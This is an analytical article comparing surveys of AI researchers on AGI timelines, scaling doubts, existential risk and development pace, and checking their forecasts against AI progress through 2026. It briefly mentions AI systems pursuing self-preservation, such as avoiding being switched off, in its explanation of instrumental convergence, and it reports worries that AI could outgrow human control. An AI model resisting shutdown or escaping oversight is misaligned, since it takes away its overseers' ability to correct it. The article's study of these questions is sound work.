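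Since 57% saw significant steps towards AGI and only 17% believed in scaling, roughly 40% or more must have thought that existing methods were getting closer to AGI but wouldn't be enough, even for language. This is direct evidence, at least for 2022, against the "dead end" headlines that followed AAAI's survey.

People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and to trust scaling (0.30). These correlations are moderate, on a scale where 0 means the answers are unrelated and 1 means that one answer fully determines the ranking of the other. Michael and colleagues describe "LM optimists" and "LM pessimists" but warn that individuals don't divide cleanly into two camps.

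### Is AGI inevitable?

Two years later, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a much larger group of AI researchers about a blunter statement, that AGI "is inevitable". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI categories on the preprint website arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. This group is far broader than people who published at two conferences, and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

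O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both are correct because they count different things. Of the people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. The 4.3% figure is the fairest to compare with surveys that count usable answers.

With 4,260 answers, the margin of sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, but a large sample doesn't make up for a low response rate. If people who consider AGI inevitable were twice as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 34% rather than the 51% reported. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection.

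UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) presented the first results in March 2025, but respondents completed the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* rightly warns that this was before reasoning models arrived. However, the article explains AGI as a system that performs at least as well as humans at most tasks, although the UCL team gave respondents no definition.

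"Inevitable" is a strange word to use in a survey because, taken strictly, it means certain, so someone who gives AGI a 95% chance should disagree. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and may or may not think it would certainly arrive later otherwise. Many of the 51% who agreed probably meant "very likely, sooner or later". People also tend to agree with survey statements, an effect the team could have measured by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AGI may never exist.

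"Inevitable" also implies no date or method. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both call it inevitable, whatever they think of current techniques. The 51% therefore neither supports nor contradicts AAAI's result on scaling. If the same people had answered both surveys in the same proportions, at least 27% would have called AGI inevitable while doubting that scaling would produce it.

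The gamma curves in GovAI's timeline survey assume that human-level machine intelligence is certain to arrive eventually. The UCL survey suggests that many researchers don't share that assumption, since a quarter rejected inevitability and another quarter didn't commit either way. *Visions, values, voices* nevertheless reports a "sense of technological inevitability" in AI research, which is a generous description given that only a bare majority agreed.

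O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting surveys in general. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They have a point, especially when the press reduces a wide spread of answers to one year. But an agree-or-disagree question hides more. A researcher who answers 10, 40 and 200 years for the three probabilities reveals far more about how unsure they are than one who ticks "agree" next to "AGI is inevitable".

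### The biggest worry and any worry

The UCL team also compared people's views on whether AGI is inevitable with their answers to the open question about what worries them most. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable and 2% of those who did. Existential risk or alignment (making sure that AI acts as people intend) was the main worry of 1% and 5%, respectively.

Across the sample, about 3% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues see as a corrective to the attention such risks get in public debate. Other surveys seem to show the opposite. In the NLP survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic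 risks.

The percentages differ because the surveys asked different questions. The 3% counts people for whom existential risk outranks every other worry, while the 78% includes anyone who thinks it deserves some concern. Agreeing that it does also takes little effort or knowledge of the subject. Only 21% of the same experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off.

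*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* investigates why estimates of the risk range from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's effectively zero. Different timelines or views about methods could explain part of such a gap, but people can also expect the same machine in the same year and disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

### How fast AI should develop

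In the UCL survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Those who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though at 5%, the people with that worry were probably mostly not the ones who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

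The four in ten weren't necessarily asking for a slowdown, since someone content with the present pace should also disagree with "as quickly as possible". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues included the current pace as an option when they asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers also see both large benefits and large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, with a response rate of about 8%, in which 41% held this view. These researchers could easily answer either way on speed, depending on how the question is worded.

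Researchers may have become more cautious since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems.

It would be premature to conclude that support for a slowdown has grown by half from the 35% in 2023, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general. A researcher may want frontier models to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical imaging. How well the new figure represents the field also depends on who was asked and how they were chosen, and a majority reported in a news summary isn't enough to judge that.

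The new figure needn't conflict with AAAI's either, although 70% of AAAI's respondents opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control the systems. "Slowing or stopping" combines two positions. If 35% of researchers wanted to slow down and 20% wanted to stop, 55% would favour one or the other, and 80% would still be against stopping.

The self-improving systems in Sandle's title complicate the question about scaling. Larger versions of today's models might never become AGI themselves but get good enough at research to discover a method that produces it. Some of AAAI's respondents would say that scaling had then produced AGI, because it was all that people had to do, while others would disagree because the final system works in a new way. Neither AAAI's question nor the statement in the NLP survey specified how to treat this case. Future surveys could avoid the ambiguity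 by asking whether current methods can automate AI research, and then whether the result would be AGI.

Employees of the leading companies have raised the same issue, though not in a survey. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

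The 1,171 signatures don't show what share of employees agree with the statement. That share depends on the total number of employees, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it. The signers also asked for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now, so an employee who wants to go at full speed today could still have signed.

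## How the forecasts compare with what AI has done since

AI reached the mathematical goals in these surveys years or decades before researchers expected. Other forecasts were more accurate, though a few were too optimistic. These results don't directly test the HLMI forecasts, because their median dates are still decades away.

### Poker, Atari and Angry Birds

If researchers' forecasts are well calibrated, AI should reach about half the milestones before their 50% dates and the rest after. Reaching one milestone earlier or later than its 50% date therefore doesn't make the forecast wrong. Showing that researchers are too cautious or too optimistic requires a whole list of milestones.

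Zhang and colleagues found that AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones by January 2022. In July 2019, Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker, two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents had given this a 50% chance of happening. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games, which the respondents had given a 50% chance of happening by late 2033.

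Respondents to GovAI's 2019 survey predicted that AI would reach the Atari milestone in 2024, but DeepMind announced its result about six months after they answered. Those asked for probabilities gave a median 10% chance of success within a year. Of the 21 people asked how many years it would take, none expected a 50% chance of success in less than two.

Across all the milestones, AI progressed slightly more slowly than researchers forecast, although these two results alone suggest the forecasts were too cautious. Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of which milestones AI would reach by January 2022 if the forecasts were right. On average, AI reached 3.9 of the 2016 milestones in the simulations, compared with two in reality. For the 2019 list, the simulated average was 1.65 and the actual number was one. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

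Both groups of respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, before it reached any other milestone. The 2016 respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by mid-2020, but AI still hadn't done it when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in June 2022. They suggest that it may have been feasible but that no large company had made the effort. Academic labs, which usually have less computing power, had won most of the yearly competitions.

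Counting only the milestones that AI has already reached overstates how often it beats the forecasts, because the count leaves out milestones that will arrive late. But the mathematics results came so much earlier than forecast that this can't be the whole explanation.

### Mathematics

| Milestone | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2019 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2060 | 2031 | Reached by November 2025 |
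| Routinely proving publishable theorems | 2056 | 2044 | Largely reached in 2026 |

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human entrant had scored 90. The announcement came nearly five years before the date by which the 2019 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching this level, and 34 years before the 2016 respondents' date. The 2019 forecast was still reasonable, because respondents who were asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 20% within five years and 50% within ten, and AI took about six years.

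The theorem forecast was much less accurate. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The most optimistic of the 20 people asked in 2019 to name the year when the chance would reach 50% chose 2027. Those asked for probabilities instead gave a median of 3% within five years and 12% within ten.

It is less clear whether AI has met the milestone's exact wording. The milestone is better described as largely reached, because it requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, and people posed the famous open problems. It also requires AI to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously", and hundreds of successes seem routine enough. OpenAI's model must have failed on most of the problems it was given, since Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that there were about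 4,000, mostly given with a single prompt. But human mathematicians also fail to solve most open problems.

Respondents to a more recent survey made the same mistake. In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054, according to Todd. AI did so in less than two years. These researchers had already seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, so unfamiliarity with large language models can't explain the error.

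### Driverless cars, Dota 2 and the share of human tasks

The 2018 attendee survey included four questions about the near future to test how well respondents forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the questions but doesn't give the answers, so readers can't compare them with what happened.

Two of the forecasts were about driverless cars. A level 4 car drives itself without human help in a limited area or in certain conditions, while a level 5 car can do so anywhere a person could. Respondents estimated the chance that level 4 cars would be available by the end of 2019 and level 5 cars by the end of 2021. Nobody had built a level 5 car by the end of 2021. Level 4 is harder to judge, because in late 2019 Waymo was giving some rides near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, but only to a small group of testers. Whether a forecast of 90% was excellent or terrible could depend on whether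 those rides count as "available".

At ICML and IJCAI, attendees also estimated the chance that OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI's system lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019, so the right answer depends on the deadline. HLAI attendees were instead asked whether deepfakes (realistic fake videos) would affect the coming American elections. The remaining question was about the quality of DeepMind's milestones.

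The survey's overconfidence check flagged anyone who answered 0% or 100% to these questions, but a 0% answer for level 5 cars would have received a perfect score.

The survey's best-known short-range forecast is that AI could feasibly do 60% of human tasks by 2028. This will be hard to check even in 2028. The median forecast for 2023 was 40%, and three years later there is still no accepted way to tell whether it was right.

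One problem is how to weight the tasks. Suppose an office has 100 kinds of task and software can do 60 of them, but these take up only a fifth of everyone's time. The forecast would be right if you count tasks but badly wrong if you count hours. The survey's wording suggests counting tasks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't provide a list. GovAI's definition of HLMI was better in this respect because it used the tasks in O*NET, a database of what American occupations involve, but checking the forecast would still mean testing AI on thousands of them.

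Data on AI use can't settle the question either, because the forecast was about feasibility, not adoption, and assisting with a task isn't the same as doing it.

### The gaps AAAI listed

The AAAI panel doubted scaling partly because of things AI couldn't do well in early 2025. Progress since then has been very uneven.

Reasoning has improved the most. The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 2% in late 2024, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument. They can't produce a computer-checked proof of an open problem this way, so AI's 2026 results in mathematics are stronger evidence of better reasoning than the benchmark scores are.

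The gap in long-term planning has also narrowed, at least in software. By May 2026, AI could complete tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% success. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two of the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time for this task length from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models kept up with the fast trend that had begun in 2024. But mistakes are unusually easy to find and undo in software, because it can be tested after every change, while someone planning a bridge or a clinical trial may not discover an error for years.

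Progress on memory and continual learning has been mixed. AI agents now run inside software that lets them use tools and keep notes, and Todd counts improvements in this software among the four main drivers of recent progress. The notes help an agent remember which fixes it has already tried, but the panel's objection still applies to any model with fixed weights. FrontierMath can't measure this kind of progress because solving one problem doesn't depend on what the model learned from another.

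Causal reasoning may have improved in software too. An agent that changes one line of code to see whether a bug disappears is running an experiment, much like the panel's robot pushing a cup. In 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in Python programs, rose from 55% to 81%. The higher score is only indirect evidence of better causal reasoning, because a model can also fix a bug by recognising a familiar pattern.

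None of these tests involves physical work, so they provide almost no evidence about the panel's concern with the physical world. GovAI's laundry milestone would be a better test. Survey respondents gave it a 50% chance of being met by early 2026, a date that has now passed. Videos of robots folding clothes aren't enough to show that it has been met, because it also requires a minimum speed.

The progress in reasoning and long tasks doesn't show that AAAI's respondents were wrong about scaling, because people can disagree about what counts as "current AI approaches". Todd's other three drivers are pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and extra computing time while a model answers. Anyone who counts all four will see the results as a success for scaling, but those who think only of larger models and more data may credit new methods.

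### Who underestimated AI the most

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies.

Todd compared forecasts with later results informally, without combining them into a single score. He used his own forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025, and those of its experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He also included other forecasts, such as the AI Impacts one about mathematics.

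| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks AI can do with 80% success, end of 2026 | Most expected about 3 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

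On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average of all three groups. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise after a slow start. If the odds of solving a problem double every few months, a score of 2% rises to about 4% in that time, but a score of 10% rises to about 18%, so a forecast that adds two percentage points each time will soon be far too low.

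The comparison is partly biased towards finding underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too low in 2026, but it can't turn out to be too high until 2030. The work forecast, whose deadline had passed, was also too low, but much closer to the actual result. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have had large effects on employment or GDP by now.

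Todd calls company leaders only a little too optimistic because their predictions were at most a year late. He writes that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. But 18 months is also three times as long as they said, and nobody knows whether a leader who predicts AGI in five years will be wrong by one year or by ten.

Some independent forecasters also expected faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, AI becomes superhuman within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that speed, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

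### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI's check has a fixed deadline, which avoids the bias towards finding underestimates. It covers a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. They are therefore very different from a sample of conference authors, and their results mainly show how well people who expect fast progress can forecast a single year.

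| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
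| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were very accurate, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the final result. Afterwards it was about 10% too high, and the two groups of answers combined were almost exactly right.

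Respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges did. The share was lowest for the revenue question, at 58%. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Respondents expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so they did not underestimate everything. By contrast, an earlier analysis for the foundation Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. These results suggest that forecasting errors depend on the type of question and can change within a few years.

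### Why this can't correct the HLMI date

How much to correct the researchers' HLMI date depends entirely on which milestone you choose, so an 18-year error on theorems does not imply a similar error on HLMI. GovAI's 2019 respondents expected HLMI in about 40 years. The table shows when HLMI would arrive if that wait shrank in the same proportion as the wait for each milestone.

| Milestone | Expected wait | Actual wait | Adjusted HLMI date |
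|---|---|---|---|
| Beating testers at Atari games | 4.5 years | 0.5 years | 2024 |
| Publishable theorems | 24 years | 7 years | 2031 |
| Putnam competition | 11 years | 6 years | 2042 |

The first of these dates has already passed without HLMI. If you subtract the 18 years from 2060 instead of shortening the wait in proportion, the theorem result also gives 2042. A milestone that comes late, like Angry Birds, would push HLMI beyond 2060.

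The surveys give little reason to expect errors in milestone and benchmark forecasts to match errors in HLMI forecasts. In GovAI's data, people's milestone dates had no clear connection with their HLMI dates. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two people can also agree about next year's scores and disagree about HLMI by decades if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it.

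Waiting a few years won't settle much either. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so its absence at the end of that year would fit their forecast. GovAI's respondents gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, while the typical AI Digest respondent gave it about 50%. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, that will be modest evidence in favour of the GovAI forecast, under which that outcome was about twice as likely (95% compared with 50%).

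The mathematics results suggest that researchers' HLMI dates are too late, since proving theorems is one of the things HLMI must do. The results matter much more if the same abilities speed up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI may account for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the remaining obstacles to HLMI could be overcome much sooner than a 2019 survey suggests, though HLMI would still require robots that can do physical work such as plumbing.

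## Why the surveys agree and where they conflict

In AAAI's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2047. A short calculation shows how one person can believe both, even though the results seem to conflict.

### Doubting scaling and still expecting AGI

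Let S be the claim that scaling up current approaches is enough to reach AGI. S is either true or false, so a person's probability of AGI by year T is the sum of two parts:

P(AGI by T) = P(S) × P(AGI by T | S) + P(not S) × P(AGI by T | not S)

The vertical bar means "if".

Suppose a researcher, Elena, answers in 2025 and gives S a 20% chance. If S is true, she thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2047, which leaves 10% for obstacles such as war, regulation or a shortage of electricity. This contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to her overall probability. To reach 50%, she needs another 0.32 from the 80% chance that scaling isn't enough, and 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4. So if scaling falls short, she only has to assign a 40% chance to somebody finding what is missing and building AGI by 2047. That leaves 22 years. Researchers invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models,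 within the 22 years before AAAI's report.

A 50% chance by 2030 is much harder to reconcile with her doubts. Even if she keeps the 90%, other methods still need a 40% chance of producing AGI, but now within five years. That requires a chance of almost 10% per year, compared with 2.3% per year over 22 years. If Elena sticks to 2.3%, other methods have an 11% chance by 2030, and her total is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.11, or about 27%. The 90% is also too generous for 2030, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. If she lowers it to 50%, her total drops to 19%.

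Doubts about scaling mostly make very early dates for AGI less likely, and researchers in the large timeline surveys thought those dates unlikely anyway. GovAI's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, and AI Impacts' respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027. A researcher who doubts scaling could agree with either figure.

The two parts of the sum can affect each other. If scaling fails, AGI may be harder to build than expected, which should lower Elena's hopes for other methods too. But models that fall short of AGI could still do much of the research needed to find a better method, which should raise those hopes.

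AAAI's 76% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. If each of them gave S a 20% chance and everyone else gave it 70%, the average would be 32%. Nobody can work out the real average because AAAI asked people to choose a word instead of a number.

### What "unlikely" means as a number

Many people who chose "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely" may have seen at least a 10% chance, but their answers don't establish this, because people translate such words into numbers very differently. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by defining "unlikely" as a chance of at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Even under those definitions, someone who thinks the chance is 5% can correctly choose either answer.

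The table shows how much the number matters. It keeps Elena's 90% for both dates and her 11% chance that other methods produce AGI by 2030.

| Chance that scaling is enough | Chance needed from other methods for 50% by 2047 | Total chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 40% | 23% | 43% |

The exact meaning of "unlikely" hardly matters for 2047, because even somebody who is certain that scaling will fail only needs to give other methods a 50% chance. It matters a lot for 2030, since the total nearly triples between the top and bottom rows.

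A government could accept the AAAI survey's finding that 76% of respondents thought scaling current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and still have good reason to plan for AGI from those methods. About a quarter didn't call it unlikely, and some of those who did may have meant a chance of one in three. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. The sensible response is to treat the danger as serious without waiting for the experts to agree.

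### What counts as a current approach

AAAI's respondents could have taken "current AI approaches" to mean only pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, or to include two later methods as well. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which improves the model by trial and error on tasks such as maths problems and programming. The finished model can also spend extra computing time reasoning before it answers.

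The difference matters because much of the recent progress has come from outside pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, so he has seen the company's internal data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

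Kaplan also compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
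| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores only ten points above GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are rough because the models weren't all tested under the same conditions.

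AAAI ran its survey during the months when the first reasoning models came out, so "current approaches" could reasonably be read as meaning only ever larger pretraining runs or as including reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 supports the doubters' view under the first reading, but o3 counts against it under the second.

Two people can even expect exactly the same future and give AAAI opposite answers. Felix and Hana both give AGI a 55% chance of arriving by 2040, most likely through much more reinforcement learning. Felix counts that as a current approach and gives S a 70% chance. Hana doesn't count it and gives S only 10%:

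- Felix: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55
- Hana: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.55

Moving a method from one side of the sum to the other changes P(S) but not the total. Where a method is placed therefore doesn't affect the answer to a timeline question, but it can entirely determine the answer to AAAI's question.

### Better algorithms and more computing power

Better algorithms and bigger computers are distinct but hard to separate, so Kaplan's statement supports the doubters less clearly than it seems to. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab with a fixed budget could train models after a year as if its computers had become six times faster. People could disagree about whether that is a new approach or a cheaper version of the old one.

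Part of the gain also comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data is one of the three ingredients in the usual definition of scaling, but these gains came partly from selecting and filtering text, not just from collecting more.

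Patel and Han's experiment used at most 10¹⁹ calculations per model, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and left out reinforcement learning. Multiplying their two figures gives a gain of about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than double each year. That is far below Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year, so either the frontier labs know much more than they publish or the biggest improvements appear only in larger models and later stages of training.

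Labs also need computing power to find better algorithms in the first place, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a lab doubles its research computing power and keeps the same staff, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37%. Tadepalli argues that after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, not the 80% that METR estimated. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. More computing power also helps labs find new ideas, so the fact that progress depends on new ideas is a weaker reason to doubt scaling.

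Reasoning at run time is another borderline case. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that letting models use more computing power per task has probably sped up AI progress in general. Some models now keep improving even when given more computing power for a task than they ever used on one in training. This is a kind of scaling, but it doesn't require a larger model or more data.

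Pretraining hasn't stalled either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, capability scores haven't accelerated to match, and researchers disagree about why. The faster fall might come from larger training runs or from better methods, so it doesn't show what is driving progress.

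A future survey could avoid most of this confusion by splitting the question into three. It could ask how likely larger pretraining runs alone are to produce AGI, how likely AGI would be if developers also scaled up reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time, and how many entirely new ideas AGI still needs.

### Which causes move the date most

Four causes can explain why timeline surveys give different dates, and several surveys provide data for measuring them. Disagreements about methods for building AGI are not among these causes, because timeline surveys don't ask about methods. The last column divides the longer predicted wait for AGI by the shorter one.

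| Cause | What the comparison is between | Difference | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | All jobs and all tasks (AI Impacts, 2023) | 69 years | 3.9 |
| Definition | 99% and 90% of human tasks (conference attendees, 2018) | 25 years | 2.0 |
| Framing | People asked for probabilities and people asked for years (AI Impacts, 2023) | 20 years | 2.0 |
| Sampling frame | Other attendees and HLAI attendees, for 90% of tasks (2018) | About 15 years | About 2 |
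| Year of fieldwork | 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts) | 13 years | 1.6 |

Differences in definition are the first source of conflict, but the 69-year gap may not measure their effect. Sarma and colleagues cite this gap as an example of a difference in definition in one place and of a framing effect in another. In the second place they also misquote the definition of HLMI, giving Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" instead of AI Impacts' "every task". Their confusion is understandable, because the definitions alone shouldn't put the dates so far apart.

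The 25-year gap is a cleaner comparison because the same people forecast both thresholds, but that may also exaggerate the effect. Someone who sees "90%" and "99%" in the same survey will feel that the answers should differ. Someone who sees only one of them may take little notice of it, as the identical dates from Walsh's AI researchers and AI Impacts' 2016 respondents suggest. A change of definition may therefore affect forecasts much more within a survey than between surveys.

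Sarma and colleagues give a smaller range for the effect of framing, ten to 15 years, which would make it as large as the effect of the sampling frame. The ranking also depends on whether you measure the effects in years or as ratios, because doubling a 15-year wait adds 15 years, while doubling a 25-year wait adds 25. Measured as ratios, the stricter threshold, the framing and the choice of conference all have large effects of about the same size.

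Comparing forecasting groups also shows how much it matters who answers. 80,000 Hours compares two groups with excellent forecasting records that used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. In 2023, a group called Samotsvety, whose members had engaged much more with AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Some of this difference comes from the year, since ChatGPT launched in between and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022. But the gap is nearly two decades, larger than the 13 years by which AI Impacts' date moved over the same period.

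The year of fieldwork comes last in the table mainly because the latest published AI Impacts date is from 2023. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. That 37-year shift is larger than the effect of framing or conference, although 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus date rose by two years in the year to February 2026. If researchers' views have changed nearly as much since 2023, the 2047 estimate is badly out of date.

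Sarma and colleagues also mention the idea that forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The evidence is a small set of historical predictions, and the researcher surveys don't fit the idea well. The predicted wait was 45 years in 2016, 41 in 2019, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only the last is between 15 and 25, and a habit of giving the same number wouldn't produce a 14-year fall between surveys a year apart.

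### A survey of AI safety leaders

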